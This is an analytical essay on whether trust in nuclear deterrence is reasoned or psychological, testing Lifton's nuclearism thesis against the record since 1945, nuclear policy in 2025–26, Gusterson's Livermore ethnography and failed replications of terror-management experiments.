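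Colby accepts that peace under nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of "catastrophic violence", which troubles him as a Christian. He asks churchmen to consider that defenders of deterrence have thought about it and value peace. His willingness to describe its drawbacks makes him a poor fit for Lifton's picture of someone who takes refuge in illusions, but it doesn't prove that he would abandon deterrence if the evidence turned against it.

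In 1988, the political scientist John Mueller offered a different explanation of the same peace. He argued that the superpowers had won the Second World War and were fairly content with the result, and that another conventional war would have been terrible enough to deter them. In his comparison, jumping from a fiftieth-floor window is worse than jumping from the fifth floor, but hardly anyone wants to do either. One objection is that the horrors of 1914–18 did not prevent a second world war twenty-one years later, though Mueller blamed that war largely on Hitler.

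Wilson compared crediting nuclear weapons with keeping the peace to wearing garlic against vampires. He has never met a vampire, but that doesn't show that garlic works. He noted that long periods of peace also followed the Thirty Years War and the Napoleonic Wars, before nuclear weapons existed. The second example is weak, because the European powers fought in the Crimea in the 1850s and France and Prussia fought in 1870. Nuclear powers have not fought each other on that scale since 1945.

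Wilson also concedes that leaders on both sides wrote in their memoirs that the arsenals made them cautious. He argues that large stocks of germ weapons would have made them cautious too, without being useful weapons. But a deterrent only has to make leaders cautious, so the concession helps his opponents more than he allows. If the leaders were honest, nuclear weapons probably did reduce the chance of a superpower war, although nobody can say by how much.

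In 1981 Waltz attributed the peace since 1945 only partly to nuclear weapons. He also attributed it to the division of the world between two superpowers, which he thought made it easier for each side to judge the other's strength. That division has ended. If he was right that it helped, the same weapons will be less safe with China as a third major nuclear power than the Cold War record suggests.

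*Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, revisits a 2000 interview in which Waltz said that India and Pakistan could no longer fight even a conventional war over Kashmir. They had fought one in the Kargil district the year before, and it killed roughly a thousand soldiers. In May 2025 they attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days. Both conflicts stayed limited, as Waltz's theory would predict, but they show that nuclear-armed countries still take risks he thought they had given up.

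### Lifton's answer

In his 2024 interview with Crawford and Evangelista, Lifton admitted that his own theory did not easily explain this record. If nuclearism was so common, he said, one might well have feared that someone would use the weapons again, yet nobody had since Nagasaki. "We don't know the answer to that question exactly," he said. He suggested that peace movements, the memory of Hiroshima and the "imagery of extinction" it created might have mattered more than deterrence. The sociologist Dennis Wrong had similarly argued in Partisan Review (1983) that public horror of nuclear war could lead politicians to restrain generals, who could in turn restrain the technicians most fascinated by new weapons.

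Lifton's answer is most convincing in cases that deterrence does little to explain. North Vietnam could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons against the United States, nor could Argentina against Britain or the Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union. All three nuclear powers accepted losses, and two accepted defeat, without using the bomb. Fear of another nuclear power's reaction and the lack of a suitable target may have played some part, but moral revulsion probably did too.

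Lifton's explanation is less convincing for the superpowers. The image of extinction frightened their leaders largely because they expected the other side to shoot back, so in their case his explanation includes deterrence and can't easily replace it. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier psychology. He argued in the 1980s that this image makes people go numb and attach themselves to the weapons, but in his 2024 account it made them hold back. Both could be true of different people, but Lifton would then need to explain who will react in which way.

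### What eighty-one years can show

The world has gone eighty-one years, from 1945 to 2026, without a nuclear attack. Suppose that the risk of one is the same every year and call it *r*. The chance of getting through eighty-one years is then

(1 − *r*)^81

If *r* is 3.6 per cent, the chance of a run of luck this long is about 5 per cent. Statisticians usually consider a hypothesis hard to reconcile with the evidence if it makes that evidence less likely than this. The record is therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with any constant yearly risk from zero to about 3.6 per cent.

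| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without an attack | Chance of an attack in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92.2% | 5% |
| 1% | 44.3% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.5% |

The record does count against some of the more alarming predictions. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Wilson cites a Red Cross survey in which 58 per cent of American millennials expected someone to use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. If they meant that this was more likely than not, their answer implies a yearly risk of at least 6.7 per cent. At that rate, the chance of eighty-one years without an attack would have been about one in 270. The past doesn't support their estimate, though it could still be right if the risk has recently risen a great deal.

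The peaceful record is much less help in deciding between moderate worry and confidence. Such a record is about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent (0.922 against 0.443). Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance of the lower figure at about 68 per cent. Someone who began 90 per cent sure of the higher figure should still be 81 per cent sure of it. If we can't tell from the past whether the chance of an attack over the next fifty years is one in twenty or two in five, it is less odd than Waltz thought that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future". When he wrote, after thirty-five peaceful years, the record was compatible with a yearly risk of about 8 per cent.

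Whether nuclear weapons are worth having could depend on whether the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 or 1 per cent. Suppose that without the weapons the great powers would fight a war every fifty years that killed 50 million people, an average of a million deaths a year, and that the weapons prevent all these wars. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill 300 million, Wilson's figure. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, nuclear war would kill an average of 300,000 people a year, far fewer than the weapons save. At 1 per cent it would kill an average of three million a year, far more than they save. The deaths caused and prevented would be equal at a third of 1 per cent. These assumptions are invented, but they show how two people could study the same history, reason well and still disagree completely about the bomb.

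The calculation leaves out near misses. It counts 1962 as a year without an attack, but Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was even roughly right, that crisis alone was riskier than eighty-one years at 0.1 per cent a year, which add up to about 8 per cent, and the higher yearly figures are more plausible. But he was guessing, and others have thought the danger much smaller.

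The risk is not constant either. The political scientist Scott Sagan, debating Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that more nuclear-armed states would make the world less stable. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Wilson goes further and says that deterrence will certainly fail eventually because people make mistakes. This follows only if the yearly risk never falls close to zero. If the risk were 1 per cent a year for ten years and halved every decade after that, the total chance of an attack would never exceed about 18 per cent. Better communications, fewer weapons and settled borders could all lower the yearly risk, so the long-term danger depends partly on what governments do.

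When Lifton wrote in 1987 that people cling to the weapons "whatever the evidence", he assumed that there was already enough evidence to decide against them. Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack fits the view that the weapons protect people at least as well as it fits Lifton's view. But it can't justify Waltz's view that the probability of major war between nuclear states approaches zero. That much confidence has to come from Waltz's theory of how states behave.

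### Whether there was a safer alternative

An unusually frank defender of the fourth premise is Michael May, a former director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads. His essay for Roberts's collection describes three policies that Americans considered after 1945. One was to ban the weapons under international control. The United States proposed this in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it required inspections and let the Americans keep their bombs until the new system was working. Another was to use the American monopoly to stop other countries from getting the bomb, by force if necessary, which would have meant another long war. The remaining choice was deterrence.

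May thinks deterrence "worked" (the quotation marks are his), in that it prevented nuclear war under the conditions of the time, with help from alliances, economic aid and a clear line across Europe that both sides recognised. He doubts that it is moral by itself, because it holds whole populations hostage, and he doubts that it is even prudent in the long run. He writes that the arsenals probably grew to more than ten times the size deterrence required.

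That last admission limits how much the objection can prove. The four premises may justify a few hundred warheads on submarines, but the United States had about 23,000 in 1982. May attributes the larger number to domestic politics, the need to deter a conventional attack in Europe, and uncertainty about how many weapons would be enough. None of these causes requires a fear of death or a nuclear religion. But Lifton could still be partly right about the uncertainty, since a government that never feels it has enough might be careful, or it might be looking for a feeling of safety that more warheads can't provide.

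Supporters of deterrence also tend to compare it with immediate abolition, the alternative that looks most dangerous. Governments had other choices, such as keeping smaller arsenals, promising not to strike first, or storing warheads apart from missiles. Lifton and the physicians' movement spoke of "shared security", meaning that neither side could be safe unless the other was. May comes close to this idea when he writes that each side in the Cold War had to consider how secure its enemy felt.

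Roberts, who ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013, thinks governments have a duty to disarm and a duty to protect their people, and should balance the two where they can. In 2023 he judged that further disarmament would probably increase the danger, because Russia and China had no interest in making the United States feel more secure. His reliance on deterrence is reasoned in form, because he names the conditions under which he would support a different policy. His case would be more persuasive if governments had studied the alternatives as closely as their war plans, and Hymans complained that they had not.

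The record since the Cold War also supports the objection. When the Soviet threat faded, the United States and Russia dismantled most of their warheads. People devoted to the weapons for their own sake would probably not have scrapped so many. Both governments kept many warheads, though, and by 2026 the reductions had nearly ended.

### Nuclear policy in 2025 and 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Russia had suspended its part in the treaty's inspections in 2023, but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty ran out he called for a new and better one instead.

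Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The talks don't seem to have gone far. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington had preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. Its source said Russia saw no point in further proposals. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, told Sputnik that the United States wanted to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant the warheads it keeps in storage and could load onto existing missiles. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and this account leaves out Russia's refusal of inspections.

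The American argument for dropping the limits is that the country now has to deter two major nuclear powers at once. Colby predicted in 2023 that this might require more weapons. China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. But a second enemy doesn't require a matching increase if the aim is only to retaliate. If fifty surviving warheads are enough to ruin one country, a hundred are enough to ruin two, and American submarines at sea already carry several times that many. A government needs many more warheads if it hopes to destroy both enemies' missiles before launch. That is a military reason for a larger arsenal, though Waltz's version of deterrence would not justify it.

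European governments have also come to rely more on the bomb, mainly because they fear Russia and have begun to doubt American protection. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs. A month later Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said that his government would stop publishing its size. These decisions followed a real change in Europe's security, as the first premise would predict. Ungar's theory, in which governments return to the bomb for reassurance after each fright, would also predict them.

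Trump's own statements on nuclear weapons have varied. In February 2025 he said there was no reason to build new ones when the country already had so many. That October he announced that the United States would resume testing its nuclear weapons, though his energy secretary soon explained that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They did not mention negotiations on reducing their arsenals, which China has always refused to join because its own is much smaller. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) dismisses the nuclear pledge as a recycled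 vow, since Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on it in 1985. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. A government can sincerely believe the pledge and still keep all its warheads, because deterrence depends on the same belief.

Trump told the other two leaders at the start of the meeting that giving up nuclear weapons was "not an easy thing to do". Lifton might have taken this as a sign of attachment to the weapons, but Waltz would have thought it a fair description of the problem, since no country wants to disarm before its rivals. The New START limits are a better test of the two views, because the United States and Russia could have kept them without giving up any weapons.

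## Whether the psychological diagnosis can be tested

Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack can't show why people trust nuclear weapons, because someone who weighed the evidence and someone who would have trusted the weapons whatever the evidence have both lived through those years. To tell them apart, Lifton needed to know what people thought and felt, which he learned mostly by talking to them.

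### How Lifton moved from survivors to societies

In most of his work, Lifton drew conclusions about a group from themes its members shared, as he had in his Hiroshima interviews. In Lifton and colleagues, he contrasts this method with that of the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson. Erikson explained historical change through great individuals, such as Luther and Gandhi, who could resolve their own conflict only by resolving it for everyone. Lifton preferred to study groups that had suffered from history or influenced it.

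The method had one clear success. In the early 1970s Lifton and others held discussion groups with a few hundred Vietnam veterans. He came to recognise a pattern in which veterans were obsessed with the war but unable to talk about it, and swung between anxiety and numbness. Lifton took these observations, and his earlier ones from Hiroshima, to a committee consulting with the people responsible for American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which added post-traumatic stress disorder in 1980. Other researchers could then use the published list of symptoms to count cases, compare treatments and argue about the disorder's boundaries.

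Nuclearism never reached that stage. It has no agreed criteria by which two researchers could examine the same person and reach the same verdict.

Lifton's inference is also weaker for strategists and whole societies than for Hiroshima survivors. Survivors told him that they had stopped feeling, but a strategist who seems calm usually says that he is calm because deterrence works, so Lifton had to decide that this wasn't the real reason. For whole societies, Lifton (1987) relied on "collective mental pictures", which he thought make up much of what people consider real. He admitted that psychohistory, the study of how historical forces enter individual minds, was a "much-maligned" discipline.

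### Whether any reaction could count against the theory

An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If *T* is the theory and *E* the observation, the strength of the support is the ratio

P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E* | not *T*)

A report that is ten times as likely if Lifton's diagnosis is true than if it is false strongly supports the diagnosis, while a report that is equally likely either way gives no support. The objection to Lifton is that anything people report is about equally likely either way, because he can explain fear as sensing the threat of extinction and calm as numbness.

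Other psychologists reasoned this way. Grossmark describes a survey by Milton Schwebel of 3,000 students, from second grade to college, shortly after the height of the Berlin crisis in 1961. Almost half expected a nuclear war. During the first week of the Cuban missile crisis a year later, only a quarter of 300 high-school students did. Schwebel suggested that the greater danger had produced an irrational optimism, which he took as a sign of denial. He also found that older students were less afraid than younger ones, and thought the older ones might be better at defending themselves against fear. But the 1961 survey included young children, so age could explain part of the drop in the share who expected war.

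A theory can allow for both calm and fear, provided it predicts who will feel which, or when. The psychologists Locatelli and Holt thought Lifton's idea of numbing was too vague for this, because a narrow definition would misrepresent him and a broad one would be hard to measure. They asked sixty-six students, some of them antinuclear activists, how they had reacted to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war. All of them reported an emotional reaction, which suggests that those who weren't activists were not numb. Locatelli and Holt preferred the more ordinary explanations that people think an event is unlikely if they can't easily picture it, and that they get used to a constant danger as steelworkers get used to the mill. Lifton could reply that the film broke through the students' numbness, as he hoped vivid images would.

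One of Lifton's claims, that nuclear war numbs people in a way that other threats don't, is specific enough to test. Grossmark divided 125 New York students into five equal groups and gave each group the same abstract poem under a different title, which also appeared three times in the text. He asked them twelve questions about the poem, on the theory that a numb reader would remember less. He also gave them a list of thirty-three mood words and counted how often they couldn't decide whether a word described how they felt.

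| Title of the poem | Average memory score | Average number of "cannot decide" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear War | 5.04 | 5.60 |
| War | 5.16 | 4.60 |
| Death | 4.92 | 3.04 |
| Car Crash | 4.80 | 2.28 |
| Thoughts on Life | 6.28 | 4.20 |

All four frightening titles hurt memory, and the nuclear war title hurt it no more than "Car Crash" did. The mood results support Lifton better, but only in part. The nuclear group was significantly less sure of its feelings than the "Death" and "Car Crash" groups, but not than the "War" group or even the "Thoughts on Life" group. Men were also undecided almost twice as often as women, and Grossmark's averages imply that the nuclear group had about fifteen men while the "Death" group had seven or eight. This imbalance could account for about a third of the gap between those two groups, although Grossmark judged that the sex difference did not affect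 his overall comparison.

Grossmark concluded that his results did not clearly support Lifton. But they do not refute him, because groups of twenty-five can reliably reveal only large differences, and a poem might not change someone who had been numb for years. The study also tested numbing and symbolic immortality without measuring whether anyone trusted nuclear weapons.

### Treating opponents as patients

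A reviewer in First Things accused Lifton and Markusen of "psychological ad hominem argument", meaning that they explained their opponents' state of mind instead of answering them. In the review's most striking example, they attributed the Ayatollah Khomeini's fury at the novelist Salman Rushdie to fear of changes that were moving Iran slightly towards species consciousness. The reviewer then used the same method on them, suggesting that they were numb about abortion. Glynn had also attributed Lifton and Falk's views to their alienation from American politics. Because each side can so easily diagnose the other, these diagnoses don't help anyone decide who is right about nuclear weapons.

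Himal Southasian goes further than Lifton usually did and promises to describe nuclearism's "clinical picture, epidemiology, and prognosis". Doctors use these terms for diseases, but psychiatry has never recognised nuclearism as one.

In Lifton's defence, it is fair to ask why people believe something, and he didn't rely on psychology alone. He also argued that shelters would fail, that missile defences would let some missiles through and that doctors could do little after a nuclear war. A psychological explanation of why people disagree is worth having if those arguments succeed, but otherwise there is no error for it to explain.

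His colleagues were poorly placed to notice when a diagnosis had replaced an argument. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the psychologist Susan Fiske warned of false consensus among psychologists active on nuclear issues. People who agree about the weapons may think that only their opponents' opinions need explaining.

### From individuals to a nation

Lifton wrote about whole societies without measuring how common his themes were, but other researchers had surveyed the public about nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) drew on more than fifty studies of Americans since 1945, most of them surveys. Adults in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average. Most Americans didn't expect to survive a nuclear war, but they seldom worried about it and did nothing about it.

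Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying but carried on with her normal life. Some people would call her brave, and others would say she was denying reality. We can't tell from the surveys who is right. Clinical interviews had found deep fear in some people who were not typical of the public, and Fiske noted that nobody seemed to have done in-depth interviews with a representative sample. She also had a simpler explanation for inaction, that most people do little about any political issue.

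Some of her figures count against nuclearism among the public. In the early 1950s, 68 per cent of Americans thought the military could protect them completely from an atomic attack or at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s the American arsenal had become far more destructive, but people no longer believed the military could protect them in this way. Over the same period, the share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 to about 70 per cent. People may still have trusted the weapons to deter an attack, which these questions didn't cover.

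According to the Arms Control Association's *'Oppenheimer', the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023), a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought their country's nuclear weapons had been effective at preventing conflict with other countries. A majority were also unsure that they could assess the weapons' benefits or harm. If about 65 per cent gave the first answer and just over half gave the second, at least 15 per cent must have credited the weapons with preventing conflict while doubting their own ability to judge. That could be faith, but they may also have been repeating what they had heard or deferring to experts. Either way, someone who admits to being unsure fits Falk's picture of an uninformed public better than Lifton's description of a committed believer.

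Answers also depend on the question. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, about seven in ten Americans said the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, and only one in ten said it had made the world safer. Many people evidently regret that the bomb exists but think their own country's arsenal has been useful, so they depend on nuclear weapons without embracing them much.

Psychologists have still not filled the gap that Fiske described. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review of research since the Cold War, suggests that documenting and explaining how people respond to the weapons could be valuable.

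### Whether policymakers could use it

In *American Psychologist* in 1987, the psychologist James Blight argued that his profession had had almost no influence on nuclear policy, partly because it offered officials little they could use. A theory about a society's hidden terror doesn't help a president decide what to do on the third day of a crisis. Blight wanted psychologists to study how leaders had experienced the moments when nuclear war seemed close, such as the Cuban missile crisis. He later talked with surviving members of Kennedy's circle and concluded that fear had made the leaders more careful.

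Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during World War II. In *The genocidal mentality*, his review of Lifton and Markusen's book, he wrote that avoiding nuclear war was a political problem that psychological analysis could not solve.

This objection doesn't show that Lifton was wrong, because a true diagnosis can be useless to officials. He was also writing mainly for citizens, who needed a reason to stop leaving the subject to specialists. A follower of Lifton could add that officials attached to the bomb would naturally see no use for his theory, but that reply would count their lack of interest as further evidence for the theory.

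Strategists had a similar weakness. *Behavior, Society, and Nuclear War* (Tetlock, 1989), a volume for America's National Research Council, judged that much supposed expert knowledge about nuclear war was only educated opinion.

### Inside the Livermore laboratory

If nuclearism is common anywhere, it should be common among the people who design the bombs. In 1987 Hugh Gusterson, a graduate student in anthropology, moved to Livermore, California, to study the scientists at its weapons laboratory. He had been an antinuclear activist in San Francisco and had feared dying in a nuclear war. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, his views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and found that the man believed passionately in his work. Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* appeared in 1996.

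Gusterson went to a church every Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles' group and sports teams. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) puts his stay at two and a half years. But he couldn't watch the scientists do secret work, so his book, *Nuclear Rites*, relies on interviews, as Yee (1998) notes in a review of the same title. Like Lifton, he had to learn about people's inner lives mostly from what they told him.

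Gusterson told Caldicott, a physician and antinuclear campaigner who interviewed him in 2008, that he had expected the scientists to be conservative supporters of Reagan, but he met Democrats as well as Republicans, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. About three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians, mostly from moderate churches. A few evangelical designers thought their work was part of God's plan to dissolve the earth in fire, but most saw little conflict between their faith and their jobs because they were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. One said he could never work on conventional weapons because people did use them, which would make the work immoral.

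New scientists became weapons designers gradually. Each first needed a security clearance, which Gusterson saw as a rite of passage. The clearance gave them access to secrets and cut them off from outsiders, including their families. Some wives called themselves "science widows", because their husbands were away for long stretches before a test and could not talk about it when they came home.

Weapons scientists' lives centred on nuclear tests. Designers competed to have their ideas shortlisted, and those who succeeded sometimes worked eighty hours a week as the test approached. The bomb was placed in a deep hole in the Nevada desert, and the scientists watched needles flicker in a control room. Within a few hours, the ground usually collapsed into a crater. Many scientists felt a letdown afterwards. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, an essay for the Institute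 for Advanced Study, Gusterson argues that each test evaluated people as much as weapons. Tests trained apprentices and established whose judgement counted.

Lifton saw the scientists' certainty that nobody would use the weapons as a form of denial. Some of Gusterson's findings support this view. The laboratory's culture discouraged thinking about what the weapons do to bodies. Designers spoke of people being "carbonized", never burned, and used many birth metaphors for the bombs. The scientists told Gusterson that people use such metaphors for any creative work, but he thought the metaphors could also be a kind of denial.

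Professional training, which seems to have reduced Cohn's fear, explains most of this at least as well. The scientists' beliefs followed their training on other matters too. When the United States moved towards a permanent test ban, older scientists still thought they had to explode bombs to know whether they worked, while younger ones believed they could simulate some parts of a test. If calm were mainly a defence against terror, recruits should be upset when they first face the facts and then become numb. If it came from training, they should start only mildly uneasy and grow more confident with each test. Gusterson's account fits the second pattern better, but he didn't measure anyone's feelings over time.

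Even so, the designers were more certain than the evidence justified. It is reasonable to expect that deterrence will probably work, but the record since 1945 doesn't show that nobody will ever use the weapons. To that extent the designers had some faith in the weapons as protectors, whatever the cause of that faith, but it doesn't follow that they worshipped the bomb. Gusterson said their greatest fear was that their community would disappear, a fear many miners and shipbuilders would share.

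*Nuclear Rites* (University of California Press) also studies the protesters outside the gates, and concludes that they resembled the people inside in surprising ways. Comparing both sides is a good answer to the complaint that psychologists diagnose only their opponents.

### What would count as evidence

The end of nuclear testing was an unplanned experiment on the designers' confidence. In the late 1980s the laboratory insisted that it couldn't be sure ageing weapons would work without testing them. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, called the directors of the weapons laboratories to a two-day meeting to debate three physicists who favoured a test ban. On the second afternoon, by Gusterson's account, one director said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if their funding stayed the same. They got lasers, supercomputers and a budget that began at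 $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion. Designers later told Gusterson that they had great confidence in the weapons.

The new machines provided other evidence, and the money gave the laboratories a reason to change their minds, so that may not show belief surviving the loss of its main evidence. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, had argued all along that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by rebuilding them as they aged. He published this view in a report for Congress while the laboratory was saying the opposite.

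A fairer test would look at how people respond to both good and bad news. Let *c* be someone's confidence that the weapons keep her country safe and *s* the chance she gives that a coming missile test will succeed. If *a* is her confidence after a success and *b* her confidence after a failure, consistency requires that

*c* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose she is 90 per cent confident and expects nine tests in ten to succeed. If a success would raise her confidence to 91 per cent, a failure must lower it to 81 per cent. Someone who becomes surer after every success but no less sure after a failure is treating evidence the way Lifton said nuclearists do. The same rule applies to critics of the bomb who see every near-accident as proof of danger and every quiet year as luck.

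A British Trident missile veered off course in a test in 2016, and in January 2024 another fell into the sea near the submarine that had launched it, with the defence secretary on board. The government said that its deterrent remained effective. Steady support after a failed test is weak evidence of nuclearism, because a deterrent can still work when some of its missiles fail. If a submarine carries eight missiles and each has an independent one-in-five chance of failing, the chance that all eight fail is about one in 400,000. A shared fault would make that chance much higher, so steady support after investigators found a fault in every missile would be much stronger evidence.

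Accidents involving nuclear weapons are more revealing because they bear on whether the weapons make people safer. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell. Two years later another bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, and the Air Force then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. Officials changed a dangerous practice in response to evidence but kept relying on the weapons.

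Researchers could test the diagnosis without waiting for a new nuclear weapons accident by telling a random half of a sample about a past one that few people remember. If nuclearism is the right diagnosis, people would accept the facts without becoming any less confident that the weapons protect them, and might even want more weapons. If their confidence instead fell roughly in proportion to the rise in their estimate of the danger, they would be showing reasoned reliance.

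Researchers could also ask supporters whether they would exchange the arsenal for a non-nuclear force that they agreed would deter an attack equally well. People who cared only about safety should accept, because the new force would carry less risk of ending the world. Those who refused might be attached to the bomb, although researchers would first have to rule out that they didn't really believe the new force would deter as well.

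## Experiments on threat, dependence and trust in protectors

Many psychology experiments on fear, trust and risk bear on nuclearism, although few mention nuclear weapons. Lifton's diagnosis depends on two claims. The first is that a threat makes people attached to a protector, as in the last step of his account of how people move from imagining extinction to embracing the weapons. The second is that depending on the protector distorts people's judgement of risk, since without that distortion their attachment would be strange but not dangerous.

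Most of these studies compare the average scores of two groups. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary, gives an effect size *d* that can be compared across studies:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

If *d* is 0.8, the average member of one group scores higher than about 79 per cent of the other group. If *d* is 0.1, the figure is about 54 per cent, and nobody would notice the difference without a large sample.

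### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986, begins with a premise much like Lifton's. It holds that people know they will die, and that they hold off the resulting fear by believing in a culture that gives their lives meaning and will outlast them. The theory predicts that people who have just thought about their own death will defend their culture more strongly. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about the emotions their own death arouses and what will happen to their bodies, a reminder psychologists call "mortality salience". The others write about something like dental pain.

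Pyszczynski and colleagues applied the method to political violence in 2006. About forty Iranian students read answers attributed to a fellow student who either supported or opposed martyrdom attacks on the United States. Students in the control group preferred the opponent of the attacks, while those who had written about death preferred the supporter. In a second experiment, with roughly 130 American students, a reminder of death increased support for military measures that could kill thousands of civilians, including the use of nuclear weapons. *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions* (2006), a press release from Pyszczynski's university, UCCS, called the paper the first study of how fear affects attitudes towards the conflict in the Middle East.

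The press release reported the effect for "American and Iranian students", but among the Americans it appeared only in conservatives. This matters for Lifton because, if people respond to thoughts of death by defending what they already value, a reminder of death should make a hawk more hawkish and a committed pacifist more pacifist. The theory could then explain why some people hold their views about the bomb so intensely, but not why they favour it in the first place. The Iranian sample was also tiny, with forty students divided among four conditions, or about ten in each.

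Earlier experiments came closer to the idea of a protector. In *Deliver Us From Evil* (2004), Landau, Solomon and colleagues reported that thinking about death or the attacks of 11 September 2001 made Americans more favourable to President George W. Bush. They reasoned that fear of death increases the appeal of charismatic leaders.

All these findings depend on mortality salience having a real effect. By 2010, the published evidence for that effect looked very strong. A meta-analysis of the experiments found an average effect size of *d* = 0.82. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, chose the effect for a large replication partly because they expected it to replicate. They wanted to test whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed, so they needed an effect that would replicate at least some of the time.

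"Many Labs 4" reports an attempt by twenty-one American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants, to replicate a 1994 study of terror management theory. About half the laboratories followed a procedure that several experts on the theory had helped to design, and the others worked out their own from the published method. Participants wrote about death or a control topic, then judged the writers of two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical. In the 1994 study, people who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for the pro-American writer. Neither group of laboratories found this. The overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

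The laboratories in the replication collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when feelings about America may have been unusual. At least one of the original researchers had said beforehand that they would not run the study at such a time. But if an election is enough to remove the effect, the effect can't explain much about an attachment to nuclear weapons that lasted through twenty American presidential elections.

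Pyszczynski, Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger raised a different objection. Some laboratories had fewer than the forty participants per condition that the published plan required. When the three critics analysed only the laboratories that met the target, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data under forty-five combinations of rules about which people and laboratories to include. Most combinations gave evidence against the effect, so the critics' result depended on a particular choice of rules.

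Other teams that published their plans in advance have had similar results. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online, and did not reproduce the effect on patriotism. Schindler and colleagues, in *Defending one’s worldviews under mortality salience*, ran three studies, the largest with 1,356 participants. The combined estimate of the effect across the three was 0.09, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

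That figure is close to the 0.07 from Many Labs 4. Weighting the two by their precision gives about 0.08, with an interval that just excludes zero. Thinking about death may therefore affect how people defend their culture, but the effect would be about a tenth of the size reported in the published literature. An experimenter would need about 2,500 people in each group to detect an effect that small 80% of the time.

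Selective publication probably explains much of the gap. Hardly any of the published mortality salience effects are below zero, according to Replication Index, a blog about research methods. If the true effect were 0.08 and each study had twenty people per group, about two studies in five would come out negative by chance. Those results must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have analysed their data in ways that avoided them. Some psychologists still trust the effect, including a long-standing critic of the theory whose laboratory has found it more than a dozen times.

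The reminder does at least make people think of death. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with more than 3,400 students in twenty-two laboratories in eleven countries. The students wrote about either death or dental pain, and some of them then filled in the gaps in words such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six, than those who had written about dental pain. The difference was very small, and the study took place during the first year of Covid, when death was probably already on many students' minds.

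Rife and colleagues also found that death-related thoughts were more common immediately after the writing task than after a delay. Many terror management theorists had expected the opposite, because they thought people first push the thought of death away and only later feel its influence. Lifton's psychic numbing involves similar suppression, but over years rather than minutes.

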